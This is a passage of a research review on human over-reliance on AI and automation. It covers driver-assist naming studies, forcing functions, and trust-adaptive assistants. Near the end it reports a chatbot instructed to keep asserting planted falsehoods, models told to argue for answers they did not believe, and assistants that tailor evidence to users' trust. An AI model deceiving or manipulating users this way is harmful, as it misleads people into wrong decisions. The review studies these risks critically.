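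Surveys offer some evidence on whether the name misleads people. Singer and Jenness cite one by Nees (2018), in which consumers associated "Autopilot" with higher levels of automation than the names of competing systems. In another, by Teoh (2020), people were more likely to think it safe to do other things while driving if the system was called Autopilot. However, respondents may be reacting to what they have heard about Teslas as well as to the name.

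### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness avoided that problem by inventing two names for another company's system. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used Level 2 automation, and had them drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a real motorway. They covered the car's logos and told half the participants that the system was called "DriveAssist", emphasising its limits and the driver's responsibility. They told the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive", emphasising what it could do and how much work it would save.

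Both groups received the same accurate safety information, but its presentation differed. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. Other participants in each group learned about the system from a researcher who demonstrated it on the road.

| | DriveAssist (limits) | AutonoDrive (capabilities) |
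|---|---|---|
| Knew after driving that the system could not detect vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after driving that it could not detect vehicles behind the car | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |
| Share of the route driven with the system on | 92–93% | 92–93% |

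After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to pay attention throughout. Yet the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a crash in each of the eight dangerous situations the researchers described, and more willing to eat or hold a phone while driving. Tesla's defence that it told drivers to supervise the car therefore addresses only part of the problem, because people can know the rule and still misjudge how much the car will handle.

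Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so participants who took their hands off the wheel were not necessarily making a mistake. Their response when the system unexpectedly handed back control was a better test. Twenty-three percent of the AutonoDrive group took more than five seconds to grasp the wheel, compared with 6 percent of the DriveAssist group. But the groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in how many responded within four seconds, the limit the researchers had chosen. A researcher in the passenger seat also told slow participants to take over, which made the groups harder to compare.

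The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name because the pictures, wording and tone of voice changed with it. It also had no neutral description, so it is unclear whether DriveAssist lowered trust or AutonoDrive raised it. A manufacturer that wants to lower trust could reasonably start by removing whatever had inflated it, but these results don't show that also emphasizing the system's limits would lower trust further.

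AutonoDrive participants were more confident about both the situations the system could handle and those it couldn't, so the effect was not clearly selective. Emphasising the system's limits did not make people use it less, which is a mildly encouraging sign that such emphasis may not lead to disuse. But the researchers had asked everyone to use the system as much as they felt comfortable, and owners who are free to leave it off might behave differently.

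Singer and Jenness also describe a simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) that tested behaviour in a more dangerous situation. Participants first read an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car. Those who read the trust-raising version looked away from the road more, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. This is closer to direct evidence that a prior message can reduce over-reliance, though it again shows only the difference between two opposite messages.

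### How long a warning lasts

Half an hour of smooth driving weakened some of what the DriveAssist group had learned. Before the drive, 27 percent of its members wrongly believed that the system would probably or definitely slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high. Afterwards, 62 percent believed this. The drive had rarely tested such beliefs, so participants may have generalised from a good overall impression.

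Longer use can have the same effect. In an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) that Singer and Jenness review, 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road. Drivers may therefore forget a warning from a manual or dealership just as they become comfortable enough to look away. Training could remind them if they took it, and AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2026) is about developing training they will use.

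Drivers react differently to a failure if they expected it. Psychologists at Ulm University in Germany measured trust repeatedly while people sat in a simulated Level 3 car and played a game on a tablet. In the first of two experiments, with 31 participants, trust rose while the car drove without trouble, dropped when the car malfunctioned or asked the driver to take over, and then recovered. In the second experiment, some participants learned beforehand why the system might malfunction and how it would respond, and their trust did not dip after the malfunction.

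This supports de Visser and colleagues' prediction that trust holds up better after a failure that people expect. But the warning prevented a loss of trust, which is closer to the aim of trust repair than to that of dampening. The Ulm results are also trust ratings, so they don't show whether informed drivers would watch the road more carefully.

A manufacturer can eventually lose drivers' trust by not telling them about a system's problems. Singer and Jenness describe another experiment, by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people read an accurate description of adaptive cruise control, one that left out its problems, or one that added imaginary problems. Those who read the description without problems began with high trust, but after three simulated drives over six weeks they trusted the system least. They discovered the omitted problems in the simulator, but an owner whose car goes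 years without a serious failure may never discover them.

### Watching the driver

A manufacturer can also leave the driver's trust alone and act on inattention directly. Super Cruise uses a camera to follow the driver's face and eyes. Singer and Jenness describe what the 2018 version did when the driver looked away for several seconds:

1. A light bar on the steering wheel flashed green.
2. If the driver still didn't look back, the bar flashed red, the car beeped or vibrated the seat, and the system handed back control.
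3. After about ten more seconds without steering, a voice told the driver to take control, and the system stayed off for the rest of the trip.
4. If the driver still did nothing, the car came to a controlled stop, turned on its hazard lights and contacted emergency services.

These alarms respond to what the driver is doing at that moment, so they should not fade the way a lesson from a manual does. They also carry less risk of under-reliance than a chatbot warning, because a driver who looks back at the road can still benefit from correct steering. The drawbacks are needless alarms and, for drivers who lose access, trips without assistance.

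Super Cruise also worked only on mapped, divided highways, so drivers could not rely on it in places it could not handle. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with few restrictions on where Autopilot would operate. This comparison of designs does not establish how many crashes a camera would have prevented.

Cameras can detect where drivers look, but not whether they take in what they see. People in the Berlin experiments on automated diagnoses likewise looked at things without taking them in. Drivers may also ignore an alarm. The camera monitored all of Singer and Jenness's participants, yet about a fifth took more than four seconds to respond when the light bar flashed red and the car beeped. Some may have been waiting for the researcher beside them to say something.

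## Interfaces that make people think before accepting advice

A cognitive forcing function is an interface feature that makes users think before they accept an answer. Like the camera in Super Cruise, which responds to a driver's inattention, it is meant to work without changing what users believe about the system. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who may be settling on a diagnosis too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing functions on people taking advice from an AI.

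### The nutrition experiment

For each photograph of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of each. In 75 percent of cases, it identified the right ingredient to replace. In the rest, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so participants could catch the error by comparing its list with the photograph.

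Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 199. They excluded 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant used two different designs, with 12 scored questions for each. The three forcing functions were:

- **Answer first:** participants chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
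- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask:** the suggestion stayed hidden until participants clicked a button to see it.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Some participants had no AI. The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient. The last row is estimated from the published averages.

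| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing functions cut over-reliance from 64 to 48 percent and seem to have raised under-reliance from about 28 to 33 percent. Over-reliance fell by more than under-reliance rose, but overall accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. With these effects, forcing functions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79 percent of the time. That limit is rough, and would be about 90 percent if the true rise in under-reliance were two points instead of five.

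The benefit was also smaller when Buçinca and colleagues scored the full task, counting the replacement as well as the ingredient removed. Over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which could be due to chance. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show which works best.

### What users thought, and who gained

Buçinca and colleagues report that people did best on questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. The average ratings support this trade-off only weakly. People rated forcing functions as significantly more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). With forcing functions, they also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these differences was statistically significant.

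The evidence for the trade-off is therefore mainly correlations between ratings and performance. These may partly reflect differences between people, since someone who trusts the AI will tend to follow its wrong suggestions with any interface.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance from 77 to 57 percent among high scorers. The drop among low scorers, from 50 to 37 percent, was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between the two groups.

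The evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved by 21 points at finding the right ingredient, and low scorers improved by 17. High scorers were the only group to improve significantly only on the full task, where they went from 2 to 11 percent correct and low scorers went from 3 to 6 percent. Even there, a significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

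People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking rated the system lower when it used forcing functions. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. High scorers may have been reacting to the AI's errors, which they caught more often with a forcing function, rather than to the extra work.

Other users object to the friction itself. *Drag or Traction* (2026) describes a designer who copied an AI's ideas word for word when there was no friction, and who rejected every kind of friction. Another, who never copied whole ideas, used the delays to think. These are only two people, but their behavior suggests that if a forcing function is optional, the users who need it most might not use it.

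### Acting on reliance instead of belief

Forcing functions have the same purpose as strict trust dampening, but they don't always lower trust. They work by making users less likely to accept an answer just because they trust the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Disclaimers, hedges and confidence displays mostly belong to the second group.

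Changing people's beliefs about a system may not be enough to change whether they follow its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system made users' confidence in its reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The nutrition experiment had nearly the opposite result. It clearly changed what people accepted but only slightly changed how much they said they trusted the AI.

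Effort may explain the difference. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to Communications of the ACM. Accepting advice unread normally saves a good deal of effort, but it saves much less once users have already worked out their own answer.

However, answering first does not teach users when to keep their answer. In the drone experiment, people answered first and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. Bo and colleagues also had everyone answer first, yet participants often switched to wrong advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) points out that forcing functions still explain only the machine's decision. Users who prefer another answer get no help in judging it, so they can tell which advice to reject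 only if they already know enough to spot the errors.

### Later tests with clinicians and language models

Asking clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's advice has not clearly improved their decisions. *From Tool to Teammate*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised language model. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3.0 percentage points higher than those who used it as a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group beat clinicians using conventional resources by 9.9 points, and the second-opinion group beat them by 6.8. These are overall scores, so they do not show whether answering first helped when the AI was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions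 about the risk of violence.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing functions on longer output. Its 214 participants reviewed a language model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a third did both. The comparison group just clicked "Proceed".

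People who looked for assumptions had the lowest over-reliance and people who considered a changed step had the highest, though neither group differed significantly from the comparison group. The experiment therefore does not show that either exercise is better than no exercise. All four groups had already rated how ready the draft was, which may have made even the comparison group stop and think. But in Ghosh and colleagues' second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging the output correctly than the comparison group.

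The groups did not differ significantly in under-reliance or mental workload. Participants thought the exercise about a changed step was more helpful, although over-reliance was highest with it. Users' opinions are therefore a poor guide to which forcing function works.

Withholding part of the AI's answer can make under-reliance much worse, as it did when Bo and colleagues hid the model's conclusion in the jar task. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting short texts. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but *AI Watchdog* notes that showing the complete solution worked better still. When a full explanation makes an answer easy to check, providing it may be better than making users do more of the work.

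### Delay, time and effort

A delay may help only if people use it to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each reply. The delay did not change how they used the chatbot, but those who waited two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Many took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. A pause meant to encourage scrutiny could therefore make the advice seem better, especially if the screen says the AI is "processing".

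In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. They asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. For one group, the chatbot would discuss the task but not write text until the person's draft contained a position and a supporting claim. A second group had to wait equally long for text, regardless of what they had written. A third group could have the chatbot write text from the start, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-generated passages on the same topic, without AI help.

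People who had to develop a position first spent more time writing and reported more effort than those with the unrestricted chatbot, but they finished checking the passages sooner, and total time did not differ significantly. They also sent more prompts than either of the other groups with AI, so the restriction did not discourage them from using the AI.

People who wrote first checked faster and classified errors better than the group that only waited, but were about equally accurate at identifying errors. They may have known the material better, or may have hurried the second task after working harder on the first. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later, so that comparison is not fully randomised. Because people checked the passages without an AI adviser, the results do not show whether writing first makes them accept fewer wrong answers from one.

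### When a human check is worth having

In the nutrition experiment, people did worse than the AI alone whichever design they used. Accepting every suggestion would have given them the right ingredient 75 times in 100. With ordinary explanations, they lost about 21 right answers by rejecting good advice and gained two by correcting the AI. With forcing functions, they lost about 25 and gained seven. Under-reliance thus reduced their accuracy more than over-reliance did, although some of the rejections were probably careless clicks.

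If an AI's accuracy is stable, all errors are equally harmful, and human checking lowers accuracy, letting the AI decide would be better than improving the check. Human checking can still be worthwhile if the errors people catch are much more harmful than those they introduce. Human checking also matters when there is no right answer. For example, an essay is supposed to express its writer's position, and Su and colleagues cite work in which a language model's suggestions changed the views writers expressed.

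Another reason to keep people involved is that they may need to work without the AI later. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who lost access to an AI did worse than those who had never had it, unless the AI had included safeguards for learning. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested seven ways of making novice programmers engage with generated code with 82 people, then tested the two most promising with 42. The best technique asked learners to explain what each step should do before it revealed the corresponding line. Learners judged their own ability more accurately with this technique than when they received the code directly, and their mental workload did not increase. The technique corrected learners' overconfidence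 in themselves, which is different from excessive trust in the AI.

Organisations also keep people in charge in case a reliable system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this safeguard with 48 doctors and final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they had been told was 96 percent accurate. Its actual accuracy was 90 percent for the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and zero percent for each following set of ten. Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice.

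Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the block where the AI was always wrong, participants who answered before seeing its advice followed it in 48 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for those who saw the advice first. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that answering first helped. The initial answers of those who answered first had not become less accurate, but their confidence in them fell, and they abandoned many correct ones. Only six of the 48 participants reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

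Schlicker and colleagues suggest judging human oversight by whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Their participants did no better than the AI alone when it was working well, and did worse than people without it once it deteriorated. Experience may help people resist bad advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a simulated AI. When its suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 percent, and that of inexperienced readers from 80 to 20 percent.

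A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that a system's error rate has risen. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility for oversight, because they can monitor results across many patients.

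## Assistants that intervene only when trust is high

Requiring a first answer or forcing a delay slows down every decision, including those of users who already check advice carefully. An assistant that could detect when someone trusted it too much could intervene only then. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* gives another reason to prefer this approach, since having to keep monitoring a display adds to people's workload.

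### Inferring overtrust from choices

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) inferred overtrust from people's choices. They reasoned that someone who hands a task to a machine must expect the machine to do it better than they would. If the machine is actually worse at it, they have overtrusted the machine. Their system showed a cue when someone made this mistake and had also made it on at least one of the previous two tasks.

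The rule can wrongly classify people as trusting the machine too much. Someone may choose the machine because it is quicker, as Okamura and Yamada acknowledge, or because they underestimate themselves. In the second case, lowering their trust in the machine would not correct the error.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to check the road for potholes. At each checkpoint, they either inspected an image themselves or left it to the drone's automatic inspection. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50 percent, while people who inspected the images themselves were still right about 86 percent of the time. An indicator on the screen always showed the current reliability of the automatic inspection. One group had only this indicator, and four other groups also saw or heard a cue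 when the rule detected overtrust.

| Cue added to the reliability indicator | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea," was the only cue that produced significantly more manual inspections than the indicator alone. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, but the 12-point gain with the written message is probably real because it is close to the 15 points expected from the extra manual inspections.

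The group with only the indicator hardly changed its behaviour in the storm, even though the screen went dark and the displayed reliability dropped. A continuous confidence display had helped McGuirl and Sarter's experienced pilots, but most of the drone participants were probably still learning what their indicator meant. Okamura and Yamada suggest that people might have responded to the indicator in a longer experiment. Every group had the indicator, so the results do not show that a cue can replace it.

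They also do not show how much the detection rule contributed, because no group saw the written message at random moments. They cannot show whether the cue made people reject good advice, either. During the storm the best policy was to ignore the automatic inspection completely, and the weather never improved, so participants had no chance to go back to using the inspection. Okamura and Yamada also left out the 78 of their 194 participants who had steered off course and run out of time.

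### Predicting whether a cue will help

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, object that Okamura and Yamada's rule counts only mistaken choices and does not account for which failures the user has seen. Someone who has just watched the machine fail at a similar task may not need a warning.

One model was trained on the choices of 151 people, who could either read images of distorted text themselves or leave them to an AI. For each image, the model predicts how likely the person is to choose the AI with and without seeing the AI's confidence. The system is designed to display the confidence when this should bring that likelihood closer to the AI's chance of success. In one case, the AI had an 85 percent chance of being right. The model predicted that the participant would choose it 35 percent of the time without the confidence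 figure and 66 percent with it, so the system displayed the figure. The same method can lower reliance when the AI is likely to fail.

The model predicted about 82 percent of choices correctly. In a test with 52 other people, the system could leave out many of the confidence figures without making people's choices worse, whereas leaving out figures at random had made them worse. But the model was sometimes badly wrong. After one participant had watched the AI fail three times in a row, the model gave a 96 percent chance that they would choose the AI, but they did the task alone.

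The system's target is also questionable. If the AI has a 70 percent chance of being right and the user has a 60 percent chance, the user should choose the AI every time, not 70 percent of the time. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method needs to account for the user's ability.

### Asking people how much they trust the AI

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had participants solve 30 problems in a row. On each one, participants answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

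Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for a written list of symptoms. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The simulated AI was right 71 percent of the time and its confidence was calibrated, except in a second version of the science task, where it was right 64 percent of the time and overconfident. On their own, laypeople were right 67 percent of the time and doctors 74 percent.

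People's trust in the AI after one problem predicted whether they accepted its advice on the next. When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 percent otherwise. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise. Trust did not necessarily cause these errors. For example, doctors who knew less about the cases might both trust the AI more and find it harder to spot its mistakes.

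### Counter-explanations

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested counter-explanations, in which an assistant gives reasons why its own answer may be wrong. In one example, the AI diagnosed acute laryngitis but added that the location of the patient's pain might suggest tonsillitis. One group never saw counter-explanations, another saw them with every answer, and a third saw them only when their most recent trust rating was above 8.

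In the third group, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10 to 23 percent, depending on the task and the AI, and raised final accuracy in those moments by 8 to 20 percent. Showing counter-explanations with every answer helped less, and with the overconfident AI, people at high trust did worse than they did with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read counter-explanations less closely when every answer has one, much as people may learn to ignore a constant disclaimer.

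Counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's answers, must also have reduced under-reliance, the rejection of right answers, in at least one setting. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by as much as 36 percent, more than over-reliance fell in any setting. Counter-explanations may work selectively because good reasons are easier to find against a wrong answer than against a right one. A reader who sees only a weak objection may reasonably become more confident in the answer.

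This advantage may have been unusually large in the experiment, because GPT-4o wrote the counter-explanations for a simulated AI that made errors by design. GPT-4o could probably have correctly answered many of the questions that the simulated AI got wrong. A real assistant that gets a question wrong may not be able to produce the best reasons against its own answer.

### A forced pause and a real language model

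In another experiment, people had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision whenever their trust was above 8. This pause, a cognitive forcing function, gave them no new information, but it reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy at high trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tested it only on the science questions with the calibrated AI.

They also replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. The model answered each science question ten times, and the assistant presented the most common answer. When a user's trust was above 8, the assistant added the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer, if there was one. When trust was below 5, it added reasoning that supported the answer it had presented. Half of the sixty participants saw these additions.

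| | No additions | Explanations chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was above 8 or below 5 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This test answers part of the objection about GPT-4o, because the model that gave each answer also generated the reasons against it. The counter-explanations could appear only when the model's ten runs disagreed, so they also signaled uncertainty, and some of the benefit may have come from that signal rather than from the reasons themselves. Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance tests for this comparison.

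### When high trust is excessive

The assistants in these experiments responded to high trust without comparing it with the AI's accuracy, so they could not distinguish excessive trust from justified trust. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may do little harm when an AI is much more accurate than its user.

The AI in the experiment was only slightly more accurate than the laypeople. If errors were independent, the calibrated version was right in about 55 percent of its disagreements with them over science questions. By the earlier formula, counter-explanations then help only if they reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than 1.2 times as much as acceptance of right advice. For the same users with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, that ratio would have to exceed about nine. Counter-explanations that helped in the experiment could therefore do harm with a much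 more accurate AI, unless their effect also became more selective.

The comparison between moments of high trust has another weakness. Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to conditions at random, but trust changed during the session. If a counter-explanation lowered someone's trust to 7, their later decisions no longer counted as high-trust. The people whose decisions still counted may have differed from the high-trust people in the group without counter-explanations. Comparing all disagreements avoids this problem, but the improvements in that comparison were smaller and did not appear in every case.

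The samples were also small. After Srinivasan and Thomason averaged results by person and left out people with fewer than three relevant decisions, most of the high-trust and low-trust comparisons had fewer than ten people per condition.

Participants learned the right answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust and see whether the counter-explanations had been useful. Most users of a medical or legal assistant rarely get such feedback. Without it, overtrust would probably last longer, but users would also find it harder to learn when to take a counter-explanation seriously.

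### Estimating trust without asking

Few people would want to rate their trust after every answer, so a practical assistant would have to estimate it. Asking for ratings did not seem to change behaviour, since over-reliance was 35 percent among people who gave them and 37 percent in a group that did not.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from a session's history, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems or a running average of its successes and failures. The best correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines how many moments of high or low trust a method finds with how many of its detections are right. For example, if 20 of 100 moments are high-trust and a method picks out 20, an F1 of 0.5 means that ten of its picks are right and it misses the other ten high-trust moments. An assistant using such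 a method would often raise doubts when trust was not high. These methods also require knowing whether the AI's earlier answers were right, which an assistant would seldom find out in ordinary use.

More detailed records of behaviour may help an assistant detect when trust is high. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who worked on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan with a chatbot whose answers contained planted false information. People who let more of the false information into their final work tended to copy and paste large blocks of text and return to the chatbot's answers repeatedly. Those who let in less tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted.

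Nine people who relied heavily on the chatbot paused, apparently in doubt, and then asked the chatbot about their doubts. It had instructions to stick to its false claims, and one participant reported that "it convinced me." A cue that makes users suspicious may achieve little if they consult only the assistant.

Liu and colleagues caution that the same behaviour can have other causes. Someone may copy text without checking it because they are short of time or do not care about the task. The researchers also had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) instead proposes an indicator of when people should rely on an AI. It reports better decisions when the indicator is applied to data from earlier studies, but leaves its effect on live users to future research.

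Many researchers also infer trust from behaviour. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that they measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. An assistant that uses such a measure could mistake a user who has carefully checked its answers for one who accepts them blindly.

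### A chatbot that tracks trust during use

The testbed in *CRiDiT* tried to both score trust and respond to it in a working chatbot. It responded when its score for the user's trust and its score for the machine differed by more than a set amount. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over a total of 144 steps. A hidden researcher sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers and chose when to correct or explain them.

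On 16 of the 25 occasions when the chatbot's performance got worse, the user's trust score did not change, even though the interface displayed the chatbot's score. Like the drone participants, these users often failed to respond to a continuous display. However, some had no reason to lower their trust because they already trusted the chatbot less than its score warranted. The trust score also depended mostly on whether users accepted answers, so an unchanged score may reflect their behaviour more than their attitude.

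When the system detected overtrust, it displayed a fixed warning that it could make mistakes and that its output should be verified. When the warning appeared alone, the trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. The score also stayed the same on 19 of 29 steps when trust was well calibrated and no warning appeared, which is further reason to doubt that the warning had much effect. When the researcher also had the chatbot correct or explain something, the score changed on 19 of 21 steps, but 14 of those changes were increases. The researcher did not choose these moments at random, and eight of the 21 came soon after a fall in trust, when trust might have partly recovered anyway.

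The testbed was also far from selective, since with its intended settings it would have detected too much or too little trust on 103 of the 144 steps. Every session began with apparent undertrust, because the machine's score started at 0.925, its result on a general knowledge test, while users' scores started at an average of 0.66. These numbers came from such different sources that the gap between them was a poor measure of whether anyone's trust was misplaced. Okamura and Yamada avoided this problem by comparing two success rates, which they could do only because they controlled the task.

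### The risk of manipulation

In *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), Colin Holbrook and Alan Wagner argue that an AI meant to advance people's goals and welfare will often have to gauge their overtrust and counter it if necessary. The drone-strike experiment they worked on together gives some support for this, since a general admission of fallibility did not stop participants from deferring to the robot. But the robot could have corrected the misunderstanding by telling everyone that its advice was random. An assistant needs to estimate an individual's trust only when giving everyone the same information would be ineffective or too burdensome.

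An estimate of trust can also help a system exploit people. A shopping assistant could use it to find when a customer is least likely to question a recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason condemn such uses and recommend telling users that an assistant is modelling their trust.

Their experiments show that a well-meant intervention can easily become deceptive. When trust was low, some participants saw a message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. To produce supporting explanations, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each option even if it did not believe the option was right, so distrustful users could receive a persuasive case for a wrong answer. The counter-explanations had a similar problem, because GPT-4o had to raise doubts even about answers it believed.

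An assistant that works this way gives a trusting user reasons against an answer and a distrustful user reasons for the same answer. It selects evidence for its effect on the user rather than for how well it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. Telling users about this would be more honest but could weaken the effect. Users who know that the assistant raises doubts whenever they seem too trusting may take those doubts as a comment on themselves rather than as evidence about the answer. The assistant could instead let every user see the same honest reasons for and against an answer, and use its estimate of trust only to decide which to show first.

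## Why researchers study trust repair more than trust dampening

Trust repair has become a recognised line of research, with its own reviews and a meta-analysis. Work on lowering trust is scattered across several fields and is seldom called dampening. Whether researchers have neglected dampening depends on how much of this work counts as dampening.

### Evidence of neglect

Pak and Rovira date the surge in repair studies to the 2018 framework, and complain that researchers keep adding experiments with little theory to connect them. Esterwood and Robert found 22 studies that tested repair with physical robots in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction) (2022). Ayoub, Kerr and Villing also review repair for social and service robots in *An Exploration of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), research on repair is still increasing.

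*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) found little research on what happens when people trust robots too much. It is a research agenda from an online workshop with 25 participants, not a systematic search. According to the paper, researchers had defined overtrust in automation by the end of the 1990s and had studied it in autopilots and factories, but robot researchers took it up only recently. The robot experiments it describes mostly demonstrate overtrust and do not test ways to reduce it. In one, by Salem and colleagues, people carried out most of a faulty robot's odd requests, even ones that damaged property or leaked information.

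Research on explainable AI, which develops ways for a system to give reasons for its outputs, has a similar slant. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that much of it emphasises preventing disuse and neglects overtrust. (Roel Visser is not the Ewart de Visser of the 2020 framework.) Many researchers assume that explanations should increase trust, although an explanation can also expose a wrong answer. Visser and colleagues cite the paper that introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions. That paper showed that an explanation could expose faulty reasoning, yet it described the general benefit of explanations as getting people to trust and use machine learning. Peters and Visser (2023) make the same argument in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, but they are also the first paper's lead authors, so the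 two papers amount to one judgement.

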